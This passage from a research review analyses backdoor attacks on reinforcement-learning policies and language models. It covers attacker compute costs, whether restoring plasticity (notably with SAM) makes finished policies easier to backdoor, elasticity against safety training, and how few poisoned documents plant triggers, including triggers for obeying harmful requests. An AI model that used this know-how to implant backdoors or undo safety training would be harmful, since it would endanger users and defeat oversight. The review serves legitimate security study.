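Suppose further training would take 1 hour without resistance and 50 hours with it, while training from scratch takes 5 hours. The attacker would train from scratch, so resistance would add 4 hours instead of 49. Injecting the backdoor from scratch can also fail. If each attempt succeeds half the time, the attacker would need two attempts on average, which raises the upper limit on the expected training time to 10 hours.

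For a small control policy, the most computation an attacker could need is very small. The networks in the backdoor studies have at most about 10,000 weights. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each example, and PPO programs often pass over each batch about ten times. Five million steps would then need about 3 trillion operations, which a modern graphics card can perform in seconds. Simulating the environment takes longer, but an ordinary computer can usually finish the job within hours, so resistance might inconvenience an attacker but would be unlikely to deter one.

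Atari policies take more compute to train, but editing them takes little. Vyas and colleagues say their edit takes minutes on a graphics card, compared with hours or days for training-time attacks. Where an edit works, the most compute an attacker would need is much lower than the amount needed for retraining.

Retraining from scratch takes far more computation for a large model. At six operations per weight for each piece of text, a model with 70 billion weights that trains once on 15 trillion pieces needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A thousand graphics cards that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second would take about six months. Few attackers could do that, so strong resistance could matter if large models have it and if no edit that takes little computation works. Dai and colleagues argue that the cost of retraining makes attacks on finished models more practical. Their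 experiments don't test this at scale, since their models had three layers and ran on consumer graphics cards.

The argument also assumes that the attacker can repeat the original training. Someone who lacks the provider's private data, or the robots that collected it, may not be able to afford to produce a convincing substitute. The attacker must also persuade people to download the substitute. A signature that ties a file to its publisher would expose a substitute and an altered copy of the original equally well.

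### Limits on what attackers can do

An attacker with access to the weights may not be able to implant every backdoor they want. Vyas and colleagues chose trigger values that suited the policy they were editing, and the attacker had to be able to place the trigger in the game's image. An attacker who wants the backdoor to respond to a natural event, such as a particular arrangement of objects, may find a direct edit much harder. Within their setting, the method was flexible, and changing the trigger's size or the target action made little difference to the damage in tests on four games.

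The trajectory-optimisation models were more sensitive. In one test on Half Cheetah, changing which three sensor readings carried the trigger lowered the success rate from 91.5% to 0%. In another, on a simulated two-legged walker, an older attack succeeded at least 99% of the time when the target action was at either end of its range but only 11% of the time when it was in the middle. An attacker who can choose any trigger and action will pick an easy combination, but one who needs a particular action in response to a particular signal may not succeed.

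Many attackers have no access to the weights. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes replacing a shared model near convergence as potentially very effective but less realistic, because it usually requires control that participants rarely have.

Attackers with less access can still do serious harm during a policy's original training. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who supplies an opponent for the victim to train against and can influence the victim only through that opponent's legal moves. With triggers in 3% of the training experience, over 90% of triggered actions succeeded, and the victim's average return fell by more than 80%. The victim learned the backdoor while learning the game, so the experiment did not test whether a finished policy would have resisted it.

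Resistance could matter most when the owner of a finished policy trains it further on experience that an attacker has influenced. That attacker can't edit the weights, change the learning algorithm or restart from random weights. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma and colleagues controlled all of the further training, but their attack success rate on the harder tasks averaged only about 0.2. An attacker who influences only the experience would probably do no better with the same methods.

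## Does restoring plasticity make a behaviour easier to implant?

Restoring a finished policy's plasticity should make it easier to backdoor if it resists because it has lost some of its ability to learn, but should matter much less if the old behaviour is interfering with the new one. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues favoured the first explanation. They inferred from the drop in attack success on finished policies that more plastic policies would be more vulnerable, and suggested that attackers could look for ways to increase plasticity.

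*Angel or Demon*, by the same group, is the main test of this prediction and supports it only in part. One plasticity intervention, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), made finished policies easier to backdoor on the harder tasks, but six others mostly did not.

### The seven interventions

| Intervention | What it does |
|---|---|
| Shrink and perturb | Scales all the weights down slightly at each update and mixes in some random ones |
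| Weight clipping | Cuts back any weight that exceeds a fixed limit |
| Spectral normalisation | Limits how much the first layer can amplify its input |
| Weight decay | Adds a small penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps each layer's signals on a standard scale |
| ReDo | Resets the least active units at regular intervals |
| SAM | Steers training towards weights where small changes barely affect the loss |

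Ma and colleagues repeated the same 47 backdoor designs and four attacks with each intervention, on both new and finished policies. This made 9,024 runs, including those without an intervention. Another 5,640 runs tested five combinations of interventions.

In ordinary training from scratch, the interventions barely changed benign performance, which averaged 0.989 without any of them and between 0.977 and 0.991 with one. Ma and colleagues concluded that larger losses during an attack came from the intervention's effect on the attack. This conclusion is reasonable for new policies but not for finished ones, because they reported no control in which finished policies received further clean training.

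The gap matters most for weight clipping. Ma and colleagues explain that clipping does more damage to finished policies because their weights are larger, so more of those weights exceed the limit. That suggests the policies were trained without clipping. Suddenly cutting their weights back could harm them even without an attack.

### Results on finished policies

The table gives the attack success rate followed by benign performance, each averaged over the four attacks. The weight-decay figures for physics control and the robots are recalculated from the individual attacks, because the published averages do not match the individual results.

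| Intervention | Classic control | Physics control | Robotic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.736 / 1.000 | 0.234 / 1.000 | 0.178 / 0.745 |
| Shrink and perturb | 0.726 / 1.000 | 0.195 / 1.000 | 0.108 / 0.516 |
| Weight clipping | 0.604 / 0.871 | 0.276 / 0.873 | 0.096 / 0.544 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.631 / 0.988 | 0.243 / 0.998 | 0.157 / 0.565 |
| Weight decay | 0.720 / 1.000 | 0.225 / 1.000 | 0.124 / 0.603 |
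| Layer normalisation | 0.729 / 0.912 | 0.178 / 1.000 | 0.125 / 0.568 |
| ReDo | 0.736 / 0.984 | 0.213 / 1.000 | 0.152 / 0.605 |
| SAM | 0.684 / 1.000 | 0.295 / 1.000 | 0.326 / 0.814 |

SAM nearly doubled attack success on the robots and raised it by about a quarter on physics control. Finished policies still resisted the attack more than new ones, but less so with SAM. On the robots, SAM reduced the gap in attack success between new and finished policies by about a third, from 0.42 to 0.28.

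Ma and colleagues conclude that SAM makes backdoors a greater threat and the other interventions mitigate them, but the results for SAM are mixed. On classic control, which accounts for 26 of the 47 backdoor designs, SAM lowered the success of all four attacks, and the average fell from 0.74 to 0.68. If each design counts equally, SAM raises overall attack success only from about 0.50 to 0.52.

About three-quarters of SAM's total gain on the robots came from one attack, TrojDRL, which rose from 0.344 to 0.778. UNIDOOR rose from 0.264 to 0.384, BadRL stayed below 0.06, and SleeperNets fell slightly.

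Weight clipping does not fit the summary either. On physics control, attack success rose from 0.23 to 0.28 while benign performance fell from 1.00 to 0.87. The harmonic mean of these averages rises from about 0.38 to 0.42, so by the measure the group preferred in *UNIDOOR*, clipping slightly helped the attacker. Ma and colleagues also tested five clipping limits with TrojDRL. Attack success was 0.24–0.31 with clipping and 0.18 without it, yet they described the result as stable mitigation. Clipping reliably damaged the policy's ordinary skill, which makes the attack easier to notice.

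The higher attack success may not mean that clipped policies learned the backdoor better. A damaged Lunar Lander policy that acted more randomly would take the target action about a quarter of the time by chance.

On the robots, the apparent protection depends on the attack. None of the seven interventions lowered TrojDRL's success, and spectral normalisation raised it from 0.344 to 0.490. Average attack success fell mainly because UNIDOOR and SleeperNets did worse. The loss of benign performance is doubtful too. The breakdown by robot implies a baseline of about 0.59 rather than 0.745, and the six interventions other than SAM averaged between 0.52 and 0.61. If 0.59 is right, those six did little extra harm, and SAM's improvement to 0.81 is larger than the 0.745 baseline suggests.

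Ma and colleagues also concluded that interventions affect attacks on finished policies more than attacks on new ones. This is true on classic control, but on the robots, layer normalisation lowered attack success by 14 percentage points for new policies and only 5 for finished ones. In the multi-agent game Predator-Prey, it cut the success rate on new DDPG policies from 0.665 to 0.212 but left the rate on finished ones almost unchanged, at 0.417 compared with 0.405.

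### Broken pathways and overlapping gradients

To explain these results, Ma and colleagues measured three properties that earlier research had linked to plasticity: weight size, effective rank and sharpness. For each backdoor design, they ranked the eight settings from 1 to 8 on each property, then averaged the ranks. They counted smaller weights, higher effective rank and lower sharpness as better.

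Their first proposed mechanism is that some interventions break the pathways behind both behaviours, and the pathways then compete to re-form. They apply this explanation to weight clipping, shrink and perturb, and ReDo. The evidence is clearest for clipping, which had an average rank of 1.28 for weight size. Since a backdoor depends on a few unusually large weights, a limit on weight size could easily disrupt it. ReDo might also disrupt it by resetting units that are inactive on the ordinary task, which may be the units that the backdoor uses.

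The second mechanism concerns spectral normalisation, weight decay and layer normalisation. Ma and colleagues argue that these make the policy represent triggered and ordinary states more similarly, so the backdoor shares more pathways with the ordinary task and becomes harder to stabilise. Their main evidence is the single case mentioned earlier, in which spectral normalisation aligned the backdoor gradient with the ordinary gradients.

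They call this "representation space compression", which is confusing because all three interventions raised the effective rank. A higher rank normally goes with better plasticity, but gradients that are too alike are a sign of lost plasticity. Spectral normalisation therefore seems to improve plasticity by one measure and harm it by another, so its failure to help attackers is little evidence for or against the *UNIDOOR* prediction.

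Weight decay is a weak test for a different reason. It penalises large weights, yet most other settings produced smaller ones (its average rank for weight size was 6.02 out of 8). On finished physics-control policies, the TrojDRL and BadRL results with weight decay match those without an intervention to three decimal places. The penalty was probably too weak to matter there, unless the tables repeat the same runs.

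### Why SAM might help a backdoor

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM instead tries to lower the worst loss within a small distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

SAM first takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This tends to move the weights to a flatter region of the loss.

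Ma and colleagues found that the range over which sharpness fluctuated during training was 635% wider under backdoor attacks than in ordinary training. The range was 99% wider for weight size and 19% wider for effective rank. They report that SAM reduced the sharpness caused by the attacks to about 2% of its former level. In their third mechanism, the backdoor creates steep directions in the loss, so SAM amplifies its gradient. SAM then settles the policy in a flat region where later updates are less likely to disturb the new behaviour.

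The sharpness measurements need some caution. Values ranged from about −25,838 to 36,426 for one backdoor on Half Cheetah, but only from −1.7 to 2.7 for one on Hopper. A negative value means the loss curves downwards in the measured direction. If the ranking treated smaller values as flatter, a strongly negative value would have counted as flatter than zero. This may be why SAM had an average sharpness rank of only 2.72 despite the large reported reduction.

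Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about SAM. Write the gradient of a batch as

$$g = \beta u + r$$

where $u$ is the direction that strengthens the backdoor, $\beta$ is the size of the gradient in that direction, and $r$ is the rest of the gradient, at right angles to $u$. Now suppose that one corrupted record counts slightly more. Compared with ordinary gradient descent, SAM multiplies that record's effect along $u$ by

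$$1 + \frac{\rho\lambda\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}$$

where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss along $u$. The extra term appears because giving the record more weight also turns SAM's uphill step towards $u$. If the loss curves steeply in that direction, the gradient at the end of the step is larger.

With $\rho = 0.01$, $\lambda = 100$, $\lVert r\rVert = 0.4$ and $\lVert g\rVert = 0.5$, the factor is

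$$1 + \frac{0.01 \times 100 \times 0.16}{0.125} = 2.28$$

The corrupted record would then have more than twice its usual effect. With $\lambda = 1$, the factor would be only about 1.01, so the theorem guarantees an increase but not a large one.

It rests on three assumptions:

- Every corrupted record has a gradient pointing exactly along $u$.
- The batch gradient has a positive component along $u$, and the ordinary task still contributes something else, so $r$ is not zero.
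- The direction $u$ is an eigenvector of the Hessian, with positive curvature.

The second assumption is mild, at least early in an attack, but the other two are strong. Many of the designs plant several backdoors with different target actions, and the gradients for these backdoors are unlikely to point the same way. No measurement shows that $u$ is an eigenvector of the Hessian. If the curvature along $u$ were negative, SAM would weaken the record's effect instead. The proof also uses a linear approximation and plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments combined SAM with Adam, which rescales each weight's update.

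The algebra is not specific to backdoors. If the ordinary task has a direction that meets the same conditions, SAM amplifies that too, so the theorem does not show that the backdoor grows stronger relative to the ordinary behaviour. The theorem should also apply to new policies, but SAM hardly changed attack success on them, which went from 0.698 to 0.697 on classic control, from 0.608 to 0.579 on physics control and from 0.595 to 0.602 on the robots. The theorem must therefore leave out something about finished policies that matters.

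Some independent evidence from image classifiers suggests that SAM strengthens a backdoor's internal effect. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, measured how much a trigger changed the output of each unit. Training with SAM increased the change in the units that responded most and sometimes reduced it in the others. They used this to help defenders, since a stronger backdoor makes the corrupted training examples easier to find. Detection rates improved by an average of about 34% across their tests. However, they trained the classifiers on corrupted data from the start, so they did not test whether SAM overcomes the resistance of a network that has already been trained.

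SAM can also be used to defend against backdoors. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) describes a defence that continues training with SAM on clean examples only. The behaviour that SAM strengthens therefore seems to depend on the training data.

### Sharpness and exploration

Lower sharpness need not mean that a policy has regained its ability to learn. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied PPO policies that draw continuous actions from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. It proved that, under certain conditions, sharpness grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$ as $\sigma$ shrinks. If $\sigma$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, $1/\sigma^2$ grows by a factor of 6.25. The gradients also get larger, and the loss comes to curve strongly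 in relatively few directions.

A policy can therefore appear to have lost plasticity because it has stopped exploring. Grieco and colleagues argue that several established remedies for plasticity loss work by affecting $\sigma$. If SAM also kept the curve wider, finished policies would try the target action more often and learn the backdoor sooner. This is plausible because SAM helped most on the robots, which all have continuous actions, but Ma and colleagues did not report how widely their policies explored.

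Exploration is unlikely to be the whole explanation. DDPG and MADDPG policies choose a single action and have no $\sigma$ to preserve, yet SAM raised attack success on finished policies in all four comparisons in the multi-agent games. For MADDPG, the success rate rose from 0.000 to 0.171 in Predator-Prey and from 0.011 to 0.212 in WorldComm.

### Combined interventions

Providers often use several interventions together, so Ma and colleagues tested five combinations. On finished robot policies, the three that included SAM had attack success rates of 0.37, 0.42 and 0.42, compared with 0.33 for SAM alone and 0.18 without an intervention. One of them also raised benign performance to 0.92, which would make the backdoor harder to notice. The two combinations without SAM had attack success rates of 0.13 and 0.17.

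The extra danger appeared only on the robots. On physics control, attacks succeeded 21% to 24% of the time with the combinations that included SAM, about the same as with no intervention and less often than with SAM alone. On classic control, they succeeded 69% to 74% of the time. Even on the robots, the averages combine very different results for individual attacks. Under the most damaging combination, TrojDRL succeeded 92% of the time and BadRL 5%.

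Ma and colleagues propose that a combination is more dangerous when its members affect different properties of the network. They measured this difference as the distance between the members' average ranks for weight size, effective rank and sharpness. The three combinations with SAM had distances of 9.43, 17.42 and 18.64, and their success rates on the robots were 0.368, 0.417 and 0.418. Success rose with distance, but the last two rates are nearly equal. On physics control, the rates in the same order were 0.229, 0.207 and 0.237, so the pattern disappears. Three combinations are too few to support a general rule.

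A training method that a provider chooses to keep a policy adaptable may also make the policy easier for someone else to alter. Testing each component separately would not reveal this. Protective effects also do not reliably add up. Weight clipping and layer normalisation each lowered attack success on the robots to between 0.10 and 0.13, but it was 0.17 with both.

In a summary for general readers, Ma and colleagues describe most of the interventions as "a slight shield against attacks". But *Angel or Demon* notes that an attacker who holds the weights can usually switch off weight clipping or ReDo without harming the policy, and can add interventions that the provider never used. Spectral and layer normalisation are harder to remove, because the policy has learned to work with them and may fail without them.

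### Whether the interventions restored plasticity

Ma and colleagues tracked weight size, rank and sharpness, but did not test how well the finished policies could learn a harmless new task. The six interventions that mostly failed to help attackers may also have failed to restore plasticity. If so, the results would not count against the *UNIDOOR* prediction.

In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in small mazes. In one experiment, they gave the agents a new set of mazes in each round. Agents that kept their weights did worse in later rounds than agents whose weights were reset each time, even though all the mazes came from the same distribution. Compared with the very long robot runs, this is better evidence that PPO policies can lose plasticity without a major change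 of task, although the losses built up over several rounds.

In these mazes, L2 regularisation and shrink-and-perturb reduced the loss of plasticity under all three kinds of change that Juliani and Ash tested. Layer normalisation preserved performance on the training mazes, but its effect on unseen mazes was inconsistent. ReDo helped less, and in one condition the agent did worse with it than with no remedy. Plasticity injection, which adds a fresh output layer, did worse than no remedy in all three conditions.

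Four of the interventions in *Angel or Demon* have some record of helping PPO agents learn: weight decay (a form of L2 regularisation), shrink and perturb, layer normalisation and ReDo. None of them raised average attack success on finished policies in any task group. This is the study's best evidence against the idea that restoring plasticity makes backdoors easier to implant.

Trying to restore plasticity does not settle the question, because the strength and timing of the intervention matter. *FIRE* (Han and colleagues) found that mild resets often leave plasticity unrestored, while aggressive ones erase useful knowledge. In its image-classification tests, ReDo and similar methods did poorly, and shrink-and-perturb worked less well than the paper's own method. An intervention that helps in one setting may be too weak in another.

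Applying an intervention throughout the attack could also erase the backdoor as it forms. Shrink and perturb, weight clipping and ReDo keep changing the weights while the policy is learning, so they might do this even if they restore the network's ability to learn. Han and colleagues avoided this problem in their reinforcement-learning tests by resetting the network once, halfway through training, and then letting it learn normally. A similar backdoor experiment would apply each intervention once to a finished policy, check that the policy could learn random targets better than before, and only then begin the attack.

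### What each view can claim

SAM provides the best support for the plasticity view. It made little difference to attack success on new policies, but it raised attack success on finished policies in the two task groups where those policies had resisted the attack. We would expect this pattern from a remedy for damage done by earlier training. But finished policies remained much harder to backdoor than new ones, and most of the other remedies did not help.

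Those failures are easier to explain if the old behaviour competes with the new one. Ma and colleagues, who favour a mixture of the two views, argue that SAM reduces the conflict by finding weights that support both behaviours. Attack success and benign performance rose together on the robots, as this explanation predicts. Weight clipping offers weaker support. In physics control, attack success rose slightly as the old skill deteriorated, but on the robots, clipping lowered attack success.

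An attacker who holds the weights can use SAM without knowing which explanation is right, because it only requires changing the training procedure, which the attacker already controls. This supports the third view, that resistance to one kind of training is weak evidence of resistance to other ways of altering the policy, although SAM by itself removed only part of the resistance.

The most useful next experiment would be to run the earlier test of compatible and conflicting behaviours with and without SAM. If SAM helped finished policies learn the compatible behaviour as much as the conflicting one, it would probably be restoring a general ability to learn. If it helped only with the conflicting behaviour, reduced competition would be the better explanation.

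## Do large language models and robot models resist in the same way?

*UNIDOOR* suggests that training makes networks less plastic. If so, large networks should also come to resist new behaviours, but the policies in its experiments were tiny, and many downloadable language models have billions of weights. Elasticity and catastrophic overtraining, two effects described in language models, sound similar, but the experiments on them did not compare trained networks with new ones. Yet attempts to plant backdoors in large models have often succeeded with very little data.

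### Elasticity and the compression argument

Language models are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that further training tends to move a fine-tuned model back towards its pretrained behaviour, a tendency the paper calls elasticity.

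Their argument treats prediction as compression. An ideal code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on a token to which the model gave probability $p$, so a token predicted at 50% costs one bit and a token predicted at 12.5% costs three. A model that predicts text well can therefore compress it well. Ji and colleagues assume that a model of limited size captures the combined statistics of all its training data down to a certain level of detail. Each dataset $D_i$ counts in proportion to its size:

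$$p = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,|D_i|}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

Suppose a phrase continues in a certain way 10% of the time in 999 million pretraining documents and 90% of the time in one million fine-tuning documents. The combined rate is 10.08%, so adding the fine-tuning data barely changes the rate.

Ji and colleagues then add a small third dataset and work out how far the model's predictions move away from each of the first two. Under their assumptions, the shift $\Delta_i$ is roughly inversely proportional to the dataset's size $|D_i|$. If the pretraining dataset is a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning dataset, the fine-tuned behaviour shifts on the order of a thousand times as much as the pretrained behaviour. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

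The theorem describes a model fitted to all the datasets at once. In practice, fine-tuning comes after pretraining, usually without the pretraining data, and it changes behaviour far more than one would expect from the 10.08% figure. The argument also attributes the pull to the amount of data, so it doesn't imply that a trained network's weights have become worse at learning.

### Training towards and away from an earlier state

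To test the idea, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a snapshot after each third of the data. They collected each snapshot's answers to new prompts. Then they trained the earlier snapshots on the later ones' answers ("forward") and the later snapshots on the earlier ones' answers ("back"). The table gives the training loss for the first and third snapshots.

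| Training loss, back / forward | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (following instructions) | 0.1666 / 0.2346 | 0.1835 / 0.2345 | 0.2341 / 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.2011 / 0.2542 | 0.1825 / 0.2429 | 0.2393 / 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 0.2845 / 0.2883 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

Going back gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, including those between neighbouring snapshots. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the published losses have no measure of spread.

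Ji and colleagues compared two directions of change in models that were already trained. What they call "resistance" is therefore different from the resistance found in the backdoor experiments. They didn't include a randomly initialised model, so their experiment can't show whether pretraining made anything harder to learn. The two directions also used different target texts, and the earlier snapshots' answers may have been easier to predict. Measuring how well an unrelated model predicts both sets of answers would help check this.

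### The rebound result

In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind, either positive film reviews or safe answers. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more examples of the first kind began with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline slowed after the initial drop.

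The initial drop also became faster as Qwen models increased in size from 0.5 to 4 to 7 billion weights, and as the text used to pretrain TinyLlama models increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. A model that starts with a higher score can fall further, which may explain some of the difference in speed but not the lower final scores.

The models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of the first kind were easier to reverse than those fine-tuned on fewer, so more training does not always make a network harder to change. This is a problem for developers who want safety training to last, and it helps attackers who want to remove it. It is less useful to attackers who want to add a behaviour that was rare in the pretraining data, as many backdoors are.

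*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides some further support for elasticity. The researchers fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by the size of the gradient each produced. They then measured how far each model's predictions were from those of its pretrained and safety-trained predecessors, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

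| Examples used | Qwen: from pretrained | Qwen: from safety-trained | Llama: from pretrained | Llama: from safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Examples with large gradients moved both models towards their pretrained versions. The gradients pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights, but only in the final layers, where correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.41. Bach and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary. They also found that the large-gradient examples were typically questions with short answers, which clash with a chat model's wordy style. The models may have been unlearning that style, in which case the size of the pretraining dataset may not have mattered.

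### Catastrophic overtraining

Very long pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as its training data grew to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. The 3-trillion-token version performed about as well as one trained on half as much text.

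Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The saved versions of the one-billion-weight model all came from a single training run in which the learning rate was falling, which complicates the comparison between them. The researchers therefore trained much smaller models, of 15 to 90 million weights, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run.

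When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of these small models, the ones that had trained for longer got worse by a larger amount. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. In a simplified linear network of width $d$, they proved that learning one more feature of strength $\sigma$ changes the loss after noise of size $\gamma$ by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

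Learning the feature lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but the noise can then damage that feature, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the loss. With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. A strong feature with $\sigma = 2$ can still be worth learning, but a weak one with $\sigma = 0.3$ raises the loss by at least 0.06. Since the network learns strong features first, training eventually reaches features that are too fragile to help.

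An overtrained model is therefore easy to change, but the changes damage what it already knew, whereas a policy that resists a backdoor fails to learn the new behaviour. The two problems can overlap. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each of six fine-tuning tasks, long pretraining eventually harmed the model's general knowledge of text on four of them and its performance on the fine-tuning task itself on two. The damaged Hopper policies look a little like this, but the physics-control policies, which kept their ordinary skill, do not.

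### Loss of plasticity in language models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues regard catastrophic overtraining as plasticity loss under another name. In their own experiments, they trained eight models, with 5 to 314 million weights outside the table that stores the vocabulary. The models first became better at learning Vietnamese as they trained on other languages, and later became worse. The decline began later in larger models, after about

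$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.83}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where $P$ is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, which roughly matches the OLMo-1B result. For 7 billion weights, it gives about 9 trillion. According to Springer and colleagues, Llama-3-8B trained on 15 trillion, so it should be past this point, although 7 billion weights is more than 20 times the size of the largest model behind the formula.

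The effect was small at first. At its best, the 314-million-weight model learned Vietnamese just over 1.5% more efficiently than after its first cycle through the languages, and the formula gives the point where such gains start to shrink. These results are therefore compatible with a large overall benefit from pretraining.

Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so switching between languages was not the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimiser before each task, so its stored averages can't explain the loss of plasticity. None of their measurements inside the network tracked that loss reliably. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, but the 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity without any steady rise in dormant units.

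How a provider trains a model can also affect how well others can fine-tune it. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *FIRE*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay. The common setting is 0.1, but models pretrained with values of 0.3 to 1.0 did best after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

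The model with the best pretraining score was not always the best to fine-tune. In a billion-weight model trained on 140 tokens per weight, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 worsened the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.706 but noticeably improved performance after fine-tuning. Stronger weight decay also lowered the rank of some of the matrices that control attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier tokens it uses. Lower rank accompanied better learning, as it did with L2 regularisation in the scrambled-digit experiments.

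Han and colleagues did not test backdoors. If the benefit extends to backdoors, a provider who makes a model easier to adapt also makes it easier for an attacker to alter. The weight decay results in *Angel or Demon* don't show whether the benefit extends this far, because Ma and colleagues applied weight decay during the attack.

### How few poisoned documents suffice

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that backdoors were no harder to plant in models trained on more text, which suggests that resistance does not grow with the amount of training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with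 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

These attacks took place during the original training, so they correspond to from-scratch injection. In a smaller experiment that is closer to the question of resistance, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its original 143,000-step run. They trained each copy on the same poisoned text, at the same learning rate, to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. All three copies learned the backdoor within four batches.

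Pythia therefore showed no sign of growing resistance over the last three-quarters of its training. Any loss could have happened earlier, as in the SAC experiments, where plasticity fell most near the start. Every example in these batches was poisoned, so no ordinary training pulled the weights back. This makes the experiment a better test of the ability to learn than of competition between old and new behaviour.

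Fine-tuned models also acquired backdoors from small numbers of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined success, even when the amount of fine-tuning data varied a hundredfold. They also taught GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch to German, which needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20, so the effect of a low learning rate can apparently be mistaken for resistance.

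One Llama result does look like resistance. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, but not after a long stretch of harmless fine-tuning. With less harmless training beforehand, the attack needed fewer examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that the harmless examples adjusted the weights in a way that made the backdoor harder to learn, though they say they have no good explanation. The effect was small, since 100 poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning worked very well.

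*BackdoorLLM (2024)*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports a similar result for a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests. The attack success rate was already 82.7% with 100 poisoned examples and rose only to 87.9% with 400.

These are mostly simple backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that producing gibberish is far easier than finding and leaking private data, and that the most advanced models have well over 13 billion weights. It treats the result as a reason to take poisoning seriously, but not as proof that 250 documents could plant a complicated behaviour in one of those larger models.

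### Model size and susceptibility

The evidence on model size is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Dillon Bowen and colleagues concluded that larger language models were more susceptible to poisoned data. Souly and colleagues' own results fit this conclusion, because larger models learned the backdoor from the same number of poisoned documents as smaller ones, despite training on over 20 times as much clean text.

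*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) found the opposite when fine-tuning LLaMA models to recognise emotions in text. The 7-billion-weight model reached 100% attack success when 3% of the examples carried the backdoor. The 13- and 30-billion-weight models needed at least 5% and 10%, respectively, for similar results. All three used the same dataset, so the larger models also needed a greater number of poisoned examples.

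The type of backdoor may explain the disagreement. The composite attack used several triggers in different parts of the prompt, and the model had to ignore them unless all were present. A larger model might learn a simple association quickly but need more examples to learn a precise combination. The composite result also comes from one dataset, so it is weaker evidence than the pretraining runs. Neither finding suggests that size alone would prevent an attacker from planting a backdoor.

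### Robot models

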